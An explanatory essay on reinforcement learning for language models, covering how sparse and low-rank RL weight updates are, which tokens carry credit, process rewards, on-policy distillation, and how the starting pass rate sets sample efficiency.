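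2. **The geometry of the pretrained model.** Moving the weights along a matrix's strongest directions (the principal ones in its singular value decomposition) tends to change the model's behaviour a lot. Zhu and colleagues argue that a step with a limited effect on the policy will mostly use weaker directions.
3. **Rounding.** bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse.

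The mathematics behind the second gate shows that a small update can't rotate the strongest directions far or change their strengths much. This is true whether the update comes from RL or SFT, so it doesn't show that RL avoids those directions. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT updates were 10 to 100 times as large as RL updates. For that reason alone, we would expect SFT to disturb the pretrained structure more than RL does.

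Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. RL visibly changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Rounding would produce the same pattern, since principal weights tend to be large and a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate RL run in which 73% of the visible changes fell on small weights, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

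In their most direct test, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of a Qwen model before training, without changing its outputs. They rotated two of the attention matrices against each other in both layers and also shuffled the attention heads in one. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the others.

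The drop in overlap shows that the locations depend on the base model's weights. It doesn't show that RL is avoiding sensitive directions, because the overlap would also fall if rounding decided which changes were visible. A rotation gives each entry of the matrix a new value, so different entries are now small, and shuffling the heads moves small weights to new positions.

Zhu and colleagues object that rounding can't fully explain why weights stay unchanged, because the 32-bit copy accumulates small updates until they are large enough to survive rounding. That is true of consistent updates, but updates in random directions can leave a typical weight unchanged for a whole run without any steering, as the calculation for 300 updates showed.

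They have other evidence for steering. Training only the principal half of the weights led to slower learning and lower accuracy than training only the other half. Rounding may again contribute to this difference, since it hides more of the changes to large weights. They also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA whose adapters start from the strongest directions of each matrix. It did no better than ordinary LoRA, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. But RL still raised accuracy with TinyLoRA, whose updates lie entirely within a matrix's strongest directions. RL can evidently use those directions, even if it mostly uses others when every weight can change.

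Someone could separate the effects of steering and rounding by repeating the comparisons on the 32-bit weights and measuring how far each weight moved instead of whether its stored value changed.

### The same places, but not always the same direction

Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the runs shared more changed weights than expected by chance. Of the weights that at least one of two runs changed in one layer's matrices, both runs changed about 58% on average, compared with about 43% by chance. This overlap is not what we would expect if RL changed only the weights that matter for success, because runs on different tasks should then change different weights.

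Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern. When two runs differed only in their random seed, 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap was still well above chance when the runs differed in seed, data and algorithm.

Many of the same weights also change repeatedly within a run. In the 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier update. Fewer than 1% of weights changed in each update, so if the changes had fallen at random, less than 10% would have been repeats. Small weights can explain at least part of this repetition, because their stored values can change at almost every update.

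The base model therefore seems to strongly influence where visible changes occur. Its small weights are in the same places whether the next task is maths or programming. The data and chance matter too, since the overlap between runs is far from complete. But the small number of changed weights and their similarity across runs don't show that RL has found the weights responsible for success. A weight can also contribute to many behaviours, so changing it may affect more than the rewarded one.

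Two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions. Wu, Li and colleagues compared the updates of independently trained RL models and found them almost perpendicular in every layer, so moving along one update makes almost no progress along the other. Their counts allow a more detailed comparison for two pairs of models:

| | Two 7B maths models | 1.5B maths model and 1.5B coding model |
|---|---|---|
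| Weights each model changed | 14% and 23% | 23% and 30% |
| Weights both changed | 11.5% | 18.5% |
| Expected by chance | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Share of these that moved in opposite directions | 49% | 10% |

The two maths models changed the same weights over three times as often as chance would predict, but the direction of change agreed no more often than a coin flip. The maths and coding models mostly moved their shared weights in the same direction. The task can't easily explain this, because the two models that agreed had trained on different tasks. (Largely the same team released both, so a shared recipe may be part of the reason.)

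Wu, Li and colleagues studied these differences because they wanted to merge models. The simplest way is to average the weights of two models that started from the same base. This worked badly for the two 7B maths models, which scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH before merging. The merged model scored 63.0%, below the base model's 71.5%. Merging two SFT models gave 71.9%, slightly above the better of the two. The researchers suggest that each RL run produces a different fragile shortcut and that averaging the weights breaks both shortcuts.

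I would treat these accuracy figures as tentative. The coding model scores 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, which suggests a problem with answer formats or scoring. Two different pairs of merged models also have identical scores, to two decimal places, on both benchmarks. The finding that the updates are nearly perpendicular doesn't depend on these scores, but it has more than one possible explanation. The runs may have found different solutions, or most of each update may be random noise, since random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

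### One strong direction and a long tail

The sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found had nearly full rank. But rank counts every direction, however weak, and rounding can raise it. For example, an update that adds the same small amount to every entry of a matrix has rank 1. If rounding hides the change at thousands of scattered positions, the visible update will generally have a much higher rank.

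For each weight matrix, Cai and colleagues took the RL update (the trained weights minus the original ones) and kept only its strongest direction. They scaled this rank-1 part up to the length of the full update and added it to the original model. Across a range of models and algorithms, the resulting models kept an average of 99.17% of the RL-trained models' accuracy. For updates from SFT or distillation, they had to keep many more directions.

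They say this recovers over 99% of the gain, but they calculate that figure as a ratio of accuracies. If training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 99% means an accuracy of 79.2%, which is 96% of the gain.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that RL updates have one direction that stands out and a long tail of weaker ones, and that the tail makes up almost all of the update's squared length. At its original size, the strongest direction would be too small to have much effect. When amplified, it can produce most of the update's effect, but the update itself is far from rank 1. Cai and colleagues also found that several of the next-strongest directions improved reasoning when used alone.

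This fits the idea that RL filters its gradient by averaging. Consistent pushes add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random pushes add up only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the consistent part should gradually stand out. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the strongest direction did slightly worse than the full update early in training and matched it later. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that the strongest direction's share of the update grew early in training, and that this direction stood out more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

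If the push is consistent, the course of training should also be predictable. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most weights, and the log-probabilities of most tokens, change roughly linearly during training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) finds a single direction for each weight matrix over a series of checkpoints, and the distance moved along it grows almost linearly. Cai and colleagues predicted the final update from the early part of a run, which is better evidence of a consistent push than a straight line fitted afterwards. Their prediction made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the final performance.

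The strongest direction affects more than reasoning, though. When Ye and colleagues kept only this direction in an RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B model, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.3% to 71.2%, and its instruction-following score fell from 78.2% to 74.6%. They conclude that the weaker directions preserve these abilities. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting model, scores 74.6% and 78.7% without any update, so it seems more likely that amplifying the strongest direction lowered the scores.

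Ye and colleagues also suggest that one direction dominates because the gradient for a weight matrix has rank 1 for any single token. But this is just as true in SFT, and the sum of many tokens' gradients can have a high rank, so it doesn't explain why RL and SFT differ.

### Updates from a teacher's scores

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of the student's own rollouts, helps show which of these patterns depend on the outcome reward. Shen and colleagues ran RL and distillation from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-8B, on problems from the same maths dataset. SFT had left 8.1% of the base model's weights unchanged. Distillation left 51.6% of the SFT checkpoint's weights unchanged, and RL left 77.2%.

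These figures don't show that a denser training signal by itself changes more weights. SFT ran for 5,375 steps with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00001, while distillation and RL used 0.000001. That tenfold difference could explain much of the gap between SFT and the other two. Distillation and RL used the same learning rate, yet distillation changed about twice as many weights in fewer steps (299 against 1,023). One plausible reason is that the teacher's scores push the weights more consistently than a noisy outcome reward does, but the batch sizes also differed, so this comparison can't confirm it.

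Shen and colleagues measured how widely each update spread over directions by dividing its total squared length by the squared strength of its strongest direction. SFT updates spread over more directions as training went on, and RL updates over fewer. Distillation updates stayed concentrated in a few directions. About a fifth of the way through training, the researchers restricted all further updates to the 16 strongest input directions each matrix had used. With this restriction, distillation worked just as well, but SFT did worse.

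Distillation thus produced a concentrated update without any outcome reward. The pattern hardly changed when Shen and colleagues kept only a random quarter of the teacher's token scores, or when they used off-policy rollouts. A concentrated update alone is therefore not evidence that a reward has filtered the gradient.

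## Which tokens matter, and what denser feedback gains

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so an outcome reward distinguishes successful rollouts from failed ones but doesn't identify which tokens helped. The model can learn which tokens mattered only by comparing rollouts, and it needs more rollouts when more tokens could have been sampled differently.

### Finding the decisive token

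Suppose a model solves an integral by substitution half the time and by integration by parts the other half. Substitution gives the right answer 60% of the time and integration by parts 10%, so the pass rate is 35%. The model also opens half its solutions with "So" and half with "Okay", which makes no difference to the pass rate. With the pass rate as the baseline, rollouts that use substitution have an average advantage of +0.25, and rollouts that open with "So" have an average advantage of zero.

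In a batch of eight rollouts, about four open with "So", and their average advantage is typically about 0.24 away from zero by chance. The opening word can easily look as important as the method. With 800 rollouts, this error shrinks to about 0.024, and the method clearly looks more important. Real rollouts soon diverge, so the same choice rarely comes up twice in the same words. The comparison still works to some extent because the same weights handle similar choices in different rollouts.

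Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, prove that the amount of credit to share out is limited. While the model writes, its chance of success moves from the pass rate $p$ to either 1 or 0. Each token shifts it up or down, and given the text so far, the possible shifts average to zero. They call the variance of the shift at a token its forking value, $\nu_t$. Because the shifts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the reward:

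$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nu_t\Big] = p(1-p)$$

In the example, the total is $0.35 \times 0.65 \approx 0.23$. The choice of method has a forking value of $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$, a little over a quarter of the total. The opening word has a forking value of zero, and later tokens account for the rest.

The total doesn't grow with the length of the rollout. At a 50% pass rate, it is 0.25 whether the rollout has 100 tokens or 100,000. If a single 50/50 choice determines the result, choosing correctly raises the chance of success from 0 to 100%. If 25 such choices share the total equally, each changes the chance of success by only about 20 percentage points, and detecting the effect of any one of them as clearly takes 25 times as many rollouts.

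Longer rollouts can also contain more irrelevant choices. In the earlier toy model, 100 rollouts reduced the noise from 100 style choices to the size of the signal. With 1,000 style choices, it would take 1,000 rollouts, each ten times as long, or about 100 times as many tokens in total. But tokens that the model is nearly certain to write add almost no noise. If the model picks one of two options with probability 0.999, the variance of the score is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. The number of rollouts needed therefore depends more on the number of uncertain tokens than on the length.

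Older methods estimate each token's contribution directly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO derives, trains a value function to predict the reward from each point in the rollout. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes VinePPO as restarting generation at intermediate steps and averaging the results. These methods need an extra model or many extra rollouts, and most practitioners use the uniform advantage instead.

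### Forking tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for the uncertain tokens. They had Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems and calculated the entropy of its next-token distribution at more than a million positions:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and 0.693 if it splits the probability evenly between two. It was below 0.01 at just over half the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Those with the lowest included word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

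They called the high-entropy tokens forking tokens and tested them by changing how randomly the model sampled. Reducing randomness at these tokens hurt accuracy much more than reducing it at other tokens, and increasing randomness at the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips groups in which every rollout gets the same result. They compared training on the gradient from every token with training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

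| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

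It isn't very surprising that most tokens can be dropped. At an entropy of 0.01, the most likely token typically has a probability of about 99.9%, so its score is close to zero and dropping it barely changes the update. It is harder to explain why the larger models did better without the low-entropy tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask encourages exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher. Responses also got longer, with the 32B model's average on AIME 2024 rising from 9,644 to 12,198 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

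They also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1% of the training problems and first needed SFT on 10,000 solutions from a Qwen model. The mask helped this model too, but its AIME 2024 scores were so low with and without the mask that they found the result less convincing.

### What a token changes

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, but it can be high even when the choice has no effect on the answer, such as between "so" and "thus". Zhao and colleagues therefore split the forking value into two factors, $\nu = C\kappa$. The fork probability $C$ is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The consequence $\kappa$ is half the average squared difference in the chance of success between draws that differ. For the choice between substitution and parts, $C$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$, so $\nu$ is again about 0.06.

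Researchers measured how much the choice of token affects success by taking responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, continuing them from several alternative tokens at the same position, and counting how often each branch succeeded. In correct responses, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. The effect of token choice on success was roughly constant over most of the entropy range they could measure, but about six times larger in the top 0.25% of tokens, or about two tokens per response. Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to where decisions happen, although the lower 80% of tokens still account for about a third of the forking value.

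Retesting the 20% mask gave mixed results. With the original training script, the mask beat DAPO by about 6 points on both AIME sets and matched it on MATH. When Zhao and colleagues used it with their own DAPO settings, it scored 3 to 9 points below DAPO. Choosing the top 20% within each response instead of across the batch raised the scores by 8 to 13 points. They explain that ranking across the batch keeps most of the tokens in long, uncertain responses, which are mostly wrong, and discards many of the tokens in short, correct ones. Each of these results comes from a single run.

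Their own method, CreditFilter, gives a token less weight the lower its entropy ranks within the response. It beat DAPO by 7.7 points on MATH and by about 10 on each AIME set, averaged over three seeds. Shuffling the weights among tokens cut the lead to between 1 and 4 points, so the gain depends largely on which tokens get the credit. But CreditFilter also reduces the weight of successes on easy prompts. Without that reduction, it scored 4 points below DAPO on MATH and 6 points above it on AIME 2024.

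Other methods measure a token's importance differently. *IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) interrupts the reasoning before and after each token, has the model answer immediately, and rewards the token for any drop in uncertainty about the answer. This shortened reasoning by up to 47% without hurting accuracy. However, a token that makes the model confident in a wrong answer also reduces its uncertainty, so the reward for the final result has to outweigh such mistakes. *SAEPO* (2026) uses the outcome more directly. It compares the internal features that are active in correct and incorrect rollouts of the same question, and adjusts the token advantages accordingly.

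In tasks where a model acts in an environment, much of the text may matter little for training. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports that fewer than 16% of the tokens in such rollouts were actions, but that by its measure they provided most of the training signal.

### Process rewards

A process reward scores each step of a solution, which narrows the search for a mistake from the whole rollout to a few lines. The scoring model can learn from human judgements of individual steps or from final results alone, which is cheaper.

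Process rewards have been hard to use. Human step labels are expensive, and Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, consider labelling individual tokens infeasible. Step labels are also coarse, since one step can contain hundreds of tokens. The reward model's scores are only predictions, so training can push a policy towards text that the model overrates. In Gernitis's runs, accuracy under a process reward eventually fell to zero.

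Wu and colleagues spread each step's score over its tokens without collecting new labels. They estimate how much the score would change if a meaningless token replaced each real one, and a gradient approximation gives all these estimates in a single forward and backward pass. For a token $i$ in a step with score $R_s$, the reward is

$$R_i = R_s\,(1 + 0.5\,w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the token's share of the total influence in that step. The algorithm adds this to the usual GRPO advantage. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over seven maths benchmarks rose from 48.0% with GRPO to 53.8%, and the method reached GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter of the steps.

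Most of that gain may come from the step scores. In a step of 100 tokens, a token's average share is 1%, which changes its reward by only 0.5%. A comparison with outcome rewards is therefore weak evidence of whether the method found the right tokens. Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding tokens that raised the step's score and penalising those that lowered it. This worked less well than using only the size of a token's influence, which is odd if the estimates identify good and bad tokens.

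### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher reads the student's rollout in one forward pass, and each token's advantage is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token's advantage is about −3.0 if the student gave it a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 2%, and about +0.4 if the student gave it 60% and the teacher gives it 90%. The sum of these advantages over a rollout, averaged over the student's samples, equals minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Training therefore moves the student towards the teacher on text the student produces.

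SFT on the teacher's solutions also provides a target for every token, but only in situations the teacher got into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, that data doesn't show how to recover.

In an example from Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025), a student model must work out how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treats the problem as arithmetic and gives a wrong number. The teacher gives its lowest scores to the tokens that begin the misguided phrases. The wrong answer gets almost no penalty, because the teacher assigns it a high probability given the reasoning before it.

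### Finding a strategy and copying it

To compare distillation with RL on equal terms, Lu then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on DeepMath, using a rank-128 LoRA adapter, and used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. Distillation matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70 to reach it. Distillation also came close to that score when all the rollouts were attempts at a single problem.

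Lu estimates that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer gradient steps than reinforcement learning and 50 to 100 times less compute. The compute saving is larger because distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches. Rollouts can be shorter because a teacher can score part of an answer, while a checker needs the whole answer. Batches can be smaller because the teacher gives information at every token instead of about one bit per episode, which makes the gradient less noisy.

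The teacher first had to be trained with 70 steps of RL, so the experiment doesn't reduce the compute needed to get the first trained model. Those steps went into trying variations, most of which presumably didn't help, and averaging out the noise in the rewards. The student needed to do neither because it copied the final policy. In Lu's view, RL uses most of its compute on search (generating rollouts and assigning credit) and little on weight updates. His comparison supports this, but it can't show how much of the compute went into finding a better strategy and how much into detecting, despite the noise, that it was better.

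The Qwen3 developers reported a similar contrast, which Thinking Machines Lab cites. Their starting model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT on a teacher's responses. RL raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in about a tenth of that, 1,800 GPU hours, though the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. The student could also learn things from the teacher that RL would have had to discover.

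Denser feedback saves compute for anyone who already has a good teacher. In his own replication, Lu raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. He estimates that more SFT on a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether generating those solutions is counted. He got this estimate by extrapolating the SFT curve to about two million prompts.

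### A model as its own teacher

A model can teach itself if its teaching copy sees something the student doesn't. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the teaching copy a worked solution $y^\star$ and the student only the problem. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y^\star, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

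which measures how much more likely the token becomes once the model has seen the solution. This removes the need for a stronger model, but it takes worked solutions, whereas RL needs only a way to check answers.

On competition maths with Qwen3-4B, self-distillation roughly matched GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. Most of that reduction probably comes from shorter rollouts, since Zhao and colleagues capped them at 1,024 tokens for self-distillation and 16,384 for GRPO.

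Self-distillation can also make a model worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) applied it to five models that reason at length before answering. Accuracy on competition problems fell by up to 17% in relative terms, and it fell further when the teaching copy was given more of the solution. Because this teacher already has the solution, it gives low scores to tokens that begin a reconsideration. After training, the models checked their work and backtracked less often. A larger teacher without the solution improved these models, but giving it the solution reversed the gain. A model without the solution still needs to detect its mistakes, so a teacher that has the solution can be a poor guide for it.

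### When the teacher's scores don't track success

*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out that a distillation score measures how far the student is from the teacher, not whether either is right. To measure how the score relates to correctness, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, subtracted the average token advantage in incorrect rollouts from the average in correct ones. A positive difference means that the teacher tends to score the student's correct rollouts higher than its incorrect ones.

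They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four different teachers. The strongest model, a 4B model trained with GRPO, was the worst teacher. Its scores persistently favoured incorrect rollouts, and the student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best results came from a weaker 1.7B model trained with GRPO, whose scores favoured incorrect rollouts at first and correct ones later. The other two teachers showed almost no preference, yet the student improved quickly at first. The measure therefore doesn't fully explain how much a student improves, perhaps because imitating a better model can help even when its scores don't separate the student's successes from its failures.

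Distillation can also lower accuracy when it uses the wrong problems. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained only on problems the student was failing, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when failures didn't dominate the training. They suggest that a teacher continuing from mostly wrong reasoning can reinforce the mistakes.

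*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) uses outcome rewards to filter the teacher's scores. It keeps a correct rollout only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and an incorrect one only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability. With a 1.5B student and a 14B teacher, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 44.0% to 46.9%, while the share of tokens used for training fell from about 90% to 70% during the run. The student improved more with fewer scores because the filter removed those that would have made correct rollouts less likely or incorrect ones more likely.

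Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, doubt that the teacher matters much. On the tokens of the final answer, the sign of the teacher's advantage disagreed with the checker 31% of the time for a 4B teacher and 51% for a 235B teacher. Training only on the rollouts with these disagreements worked about as well as training on the rest. The percentages probably overstate the problem, because a teacher is unlikely to penalise a wrong answer that follows naturally from the text before it, as in the frying-pan example.

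In another experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, they removed the teacher and gave a fixed advantage of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities under the student. The student improved about as much as with distillation. A refined version that penalized tokens more where entropy was higher raised Qwen3-1.7B from about 13% to 49% on AIME 2024 without a teacher or a reward.

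But Ding and Zhang had switched off Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode. In their work on token rewards, Wu and colleagues found that the same model scored 13.4% with the mode off and 46.7% with it on. With the fixed penalty, responses also grew to about 12,000 tokens. The training may therefore have brought back long reasoning that the model had already learned. If so, part of the gain from distillation into the same student may come from the same effect. Distillation experiments with such students need a control like this one to show whether the gain comes from the teacher.

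### Density or relevance

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, varied the teacher while keeping the feedback equally dense. They either trained the student, Qwen3-1.7B, directly with GRPO or distilled a larger model into it, first on the teacher's responses and then on the student's own. They distilled each teacher both before and after training it with GRPO.

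| How the student learned | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation, 8B teacher before RL | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation, 8B teacher after RL | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Distillation, 14B teacher before RL | 72.8% | 16.7% |
| Distillation, 14B teacher after RL | 78.6% | 24.6% |

Before the teachers were trained with RL, either teacher's token scores helped the student less than one outcome reward per rollout. After RL, their scores helped it more. The researchers found the same order with Llama models, where distillation from a 70B teacher that hadn't had RL reached 55.4% on MATH, below the 59.8% from training the 8B student directly. They kept the number of labelled problems fixed but not the compute, and RL on a larger teacher takes more compute per rollout.

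They conclude that scarce labelled problems should be used to train the teacher first, and that RL on the student should come after distillation. Using half of the problems for the 8B teacher and distillation brought the student to 75.4% on MATH. GRPO on the other half then raised this to 78.5%, while further training on the first half reached only 75.7%.

We can also keep the teacher but use its scores on only a few tokens. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) chooses them by estimating, for each position, how large the distillation gradient is compared with the noise from sampling a single token. For most tokens the noise was larger. On medical questions, training on only the 0.1% of tokens that ranked highest by this measure, about one per rollout, raised the student from 38.2% to 45.3%, compared with 45.8% from training on every token. On maths problems with a 1.5B student, training on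 0.1% of tokens chosen this way recovered about 70% of the average gain from full distillation, while a random 0.1% recovered only about 25%.

One score per rollout is as sparse as an outcome reward, but it applies to a particular token. Choosing that token still requires dense information, namely the teacher's predictions at every position. Scoring more tokens can even reduce accuracy. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), ignoring a random fifth of the tokens raised MATH accuracy by 8.2 points over using them all.

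Researchers disagree about which tokens to keep. *Less is More* (2026) got its best results by training on the start of each rollout, because later tokens often just carry out a plan the model has already chosen. But in the medical tests, training on only the first 0.1% of tokens brought almost no gain. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) nearly matched full distillation with fewer than 10% of tokens by picking those where the student was confident and the teacher disagreed. Such tokens have low entropy, so the forking-token rule would discard them. Outcome rewards reveal this kind of mistake only if the student happens to write something else and succeeds, whereas a teacher can flag it in the first rollout.

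Relevance therefore explains more of the gain than density does. Dense scores from a teacher not trained with RL did worse than one outcome reward per rollout, while a few well-placed scores from a good teacher did almost as well as using all of its scores. Density mainly reduces the compute needed to learn from relevant feedback, because it allows shorter rollouts and smaller batches. Lu's controlled comparison used feedback that was both relevant and dense. His teacher differed from the student only in what 70 steps of RL had changed, so almost every disagreement between them reflected training on success and failure.

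## Why the starting model decides how many samples are needed

Lu could train a teacher in 70 steps of RL only because the base model already solved some of the problems. A reward separates successes from failures, so the model learns nothing from it until its attempts include both.

### How the pass rate sets the speed of learning

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight rollouts include both a success and a failure is

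$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. With eight samples per group, about 8% of groups meet this condition when the model's pass rate is 1%, compared with about 99% when it is 50%.

In the toy model with one decisive logit, the expected policy gradient on that logit is $p(1-p)$, while the SFT gradient on correct demonstrations is $1-p$. The last two columns of the table below show how many steps each method takes to reach a pass rate of 50%, with a learning rate of 1 and no sampling noise.

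| Starting pass rate | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Rollouts per such group | Policy-gradient steps | SFT steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,004 | about 1,000 | 8 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 | about 110 | 6 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A tenfold drop in the starting pass rate makes the policy gradient roughly ten times slower but adds only two or three steps to SFT. GRPO's extra weight on a lone success makes learning about 2.6 times faster, but the speed is still proportional to the pass rate.

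Learning speeds up as the pass rate rises, so a run can look stuck for a long time and then improve quickly. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that eight rollouts can only give measured success rates from 0/8 to 8/8, in steps of 1/8. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries usually scores 0/8, the same as one it can never solve.

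Several common practices keep pass rates away from zero. A curriculum starts with easier problems and adds harder ones as the model gets better. In self-play, the model competes against a copy of itself, so it wins about half the time even as it improves. Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on worked solutions before RL. In the toy model, five SFT steps raise the pass rate from 0.1% to about 10%, and the policy gradient then needs about 14 steps to reach 50%, instead of about 1,000.

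### Starting from random weights

Suppose a task takes 20 yes-or-no decisions and gives a reward only if all of them are right. A network that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. A pretrained model that gets each decision right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. Neither model can do the task reliably, but only the second succeeds often enough to learn from outcome rewards in a reasonable time.

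RL without a good starting model has often needed enormous amounts of experience. The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

Newer methods need far less experience on simpler games. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, reached an average score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human baseline. It learns a model of the game, uses it to plan ahead, and revisits old experience as the model improves. Such agents still do badly on some games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore for a long time.

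If each token counts as an action, one gradient step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 2.6 million actions at the rollout length assumed earlier, which is 26 times the whole budget for an Atari game. The small number of gradient steps therefore doesn't mean that the policy gradient learns more from each action.

### Training on a single problem

A run can also look efficient because it uses few prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem. Accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% on the MATH subset and 35.9% on average.

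Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts. With one of the best problems, the model took 1,860 steps, or 1.9 million rollouts, to reach its highest MATH score. The run on 1,209 problems peaked after 1,160 steps, or 1.2 million rollouts. Training on one problem was therefore efficient in prompts but not in rollouts, and Wang and colleagues note that it may need more compute than ordinary training.

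That problem is to find the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8. At a pass rate of 6.3%, about 41% of groups of eight answers contain both a success and a failure, so the model had plenty to learn from.

The model almost never earned a reward on two other problems, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard. Training on the first alone raised the MATH score by 18 points, and training on the second alone raised it by 9, compared with 28 to 38 points for the other single problems the researchers list.

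The model solved its training problem almost every time within 100 steps, yet its test scores kept rising. When it trained on a geometry problem, its average over the six benchmarks rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The training objective included a bonus for varied outputs, which caused occasional mistakes, so some groups still contained a failure that GRPO could use. Without the bonus, the model improved little after about step 150.

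#### Why one problem is enough

Much of the gain came from learning to finish with an answer that the checker could read. Before training, the model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses to the MATH problems. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 72.8%, so the format reward achieved 29.4 points of that 36.8-point gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) also interprets the experiment this way.

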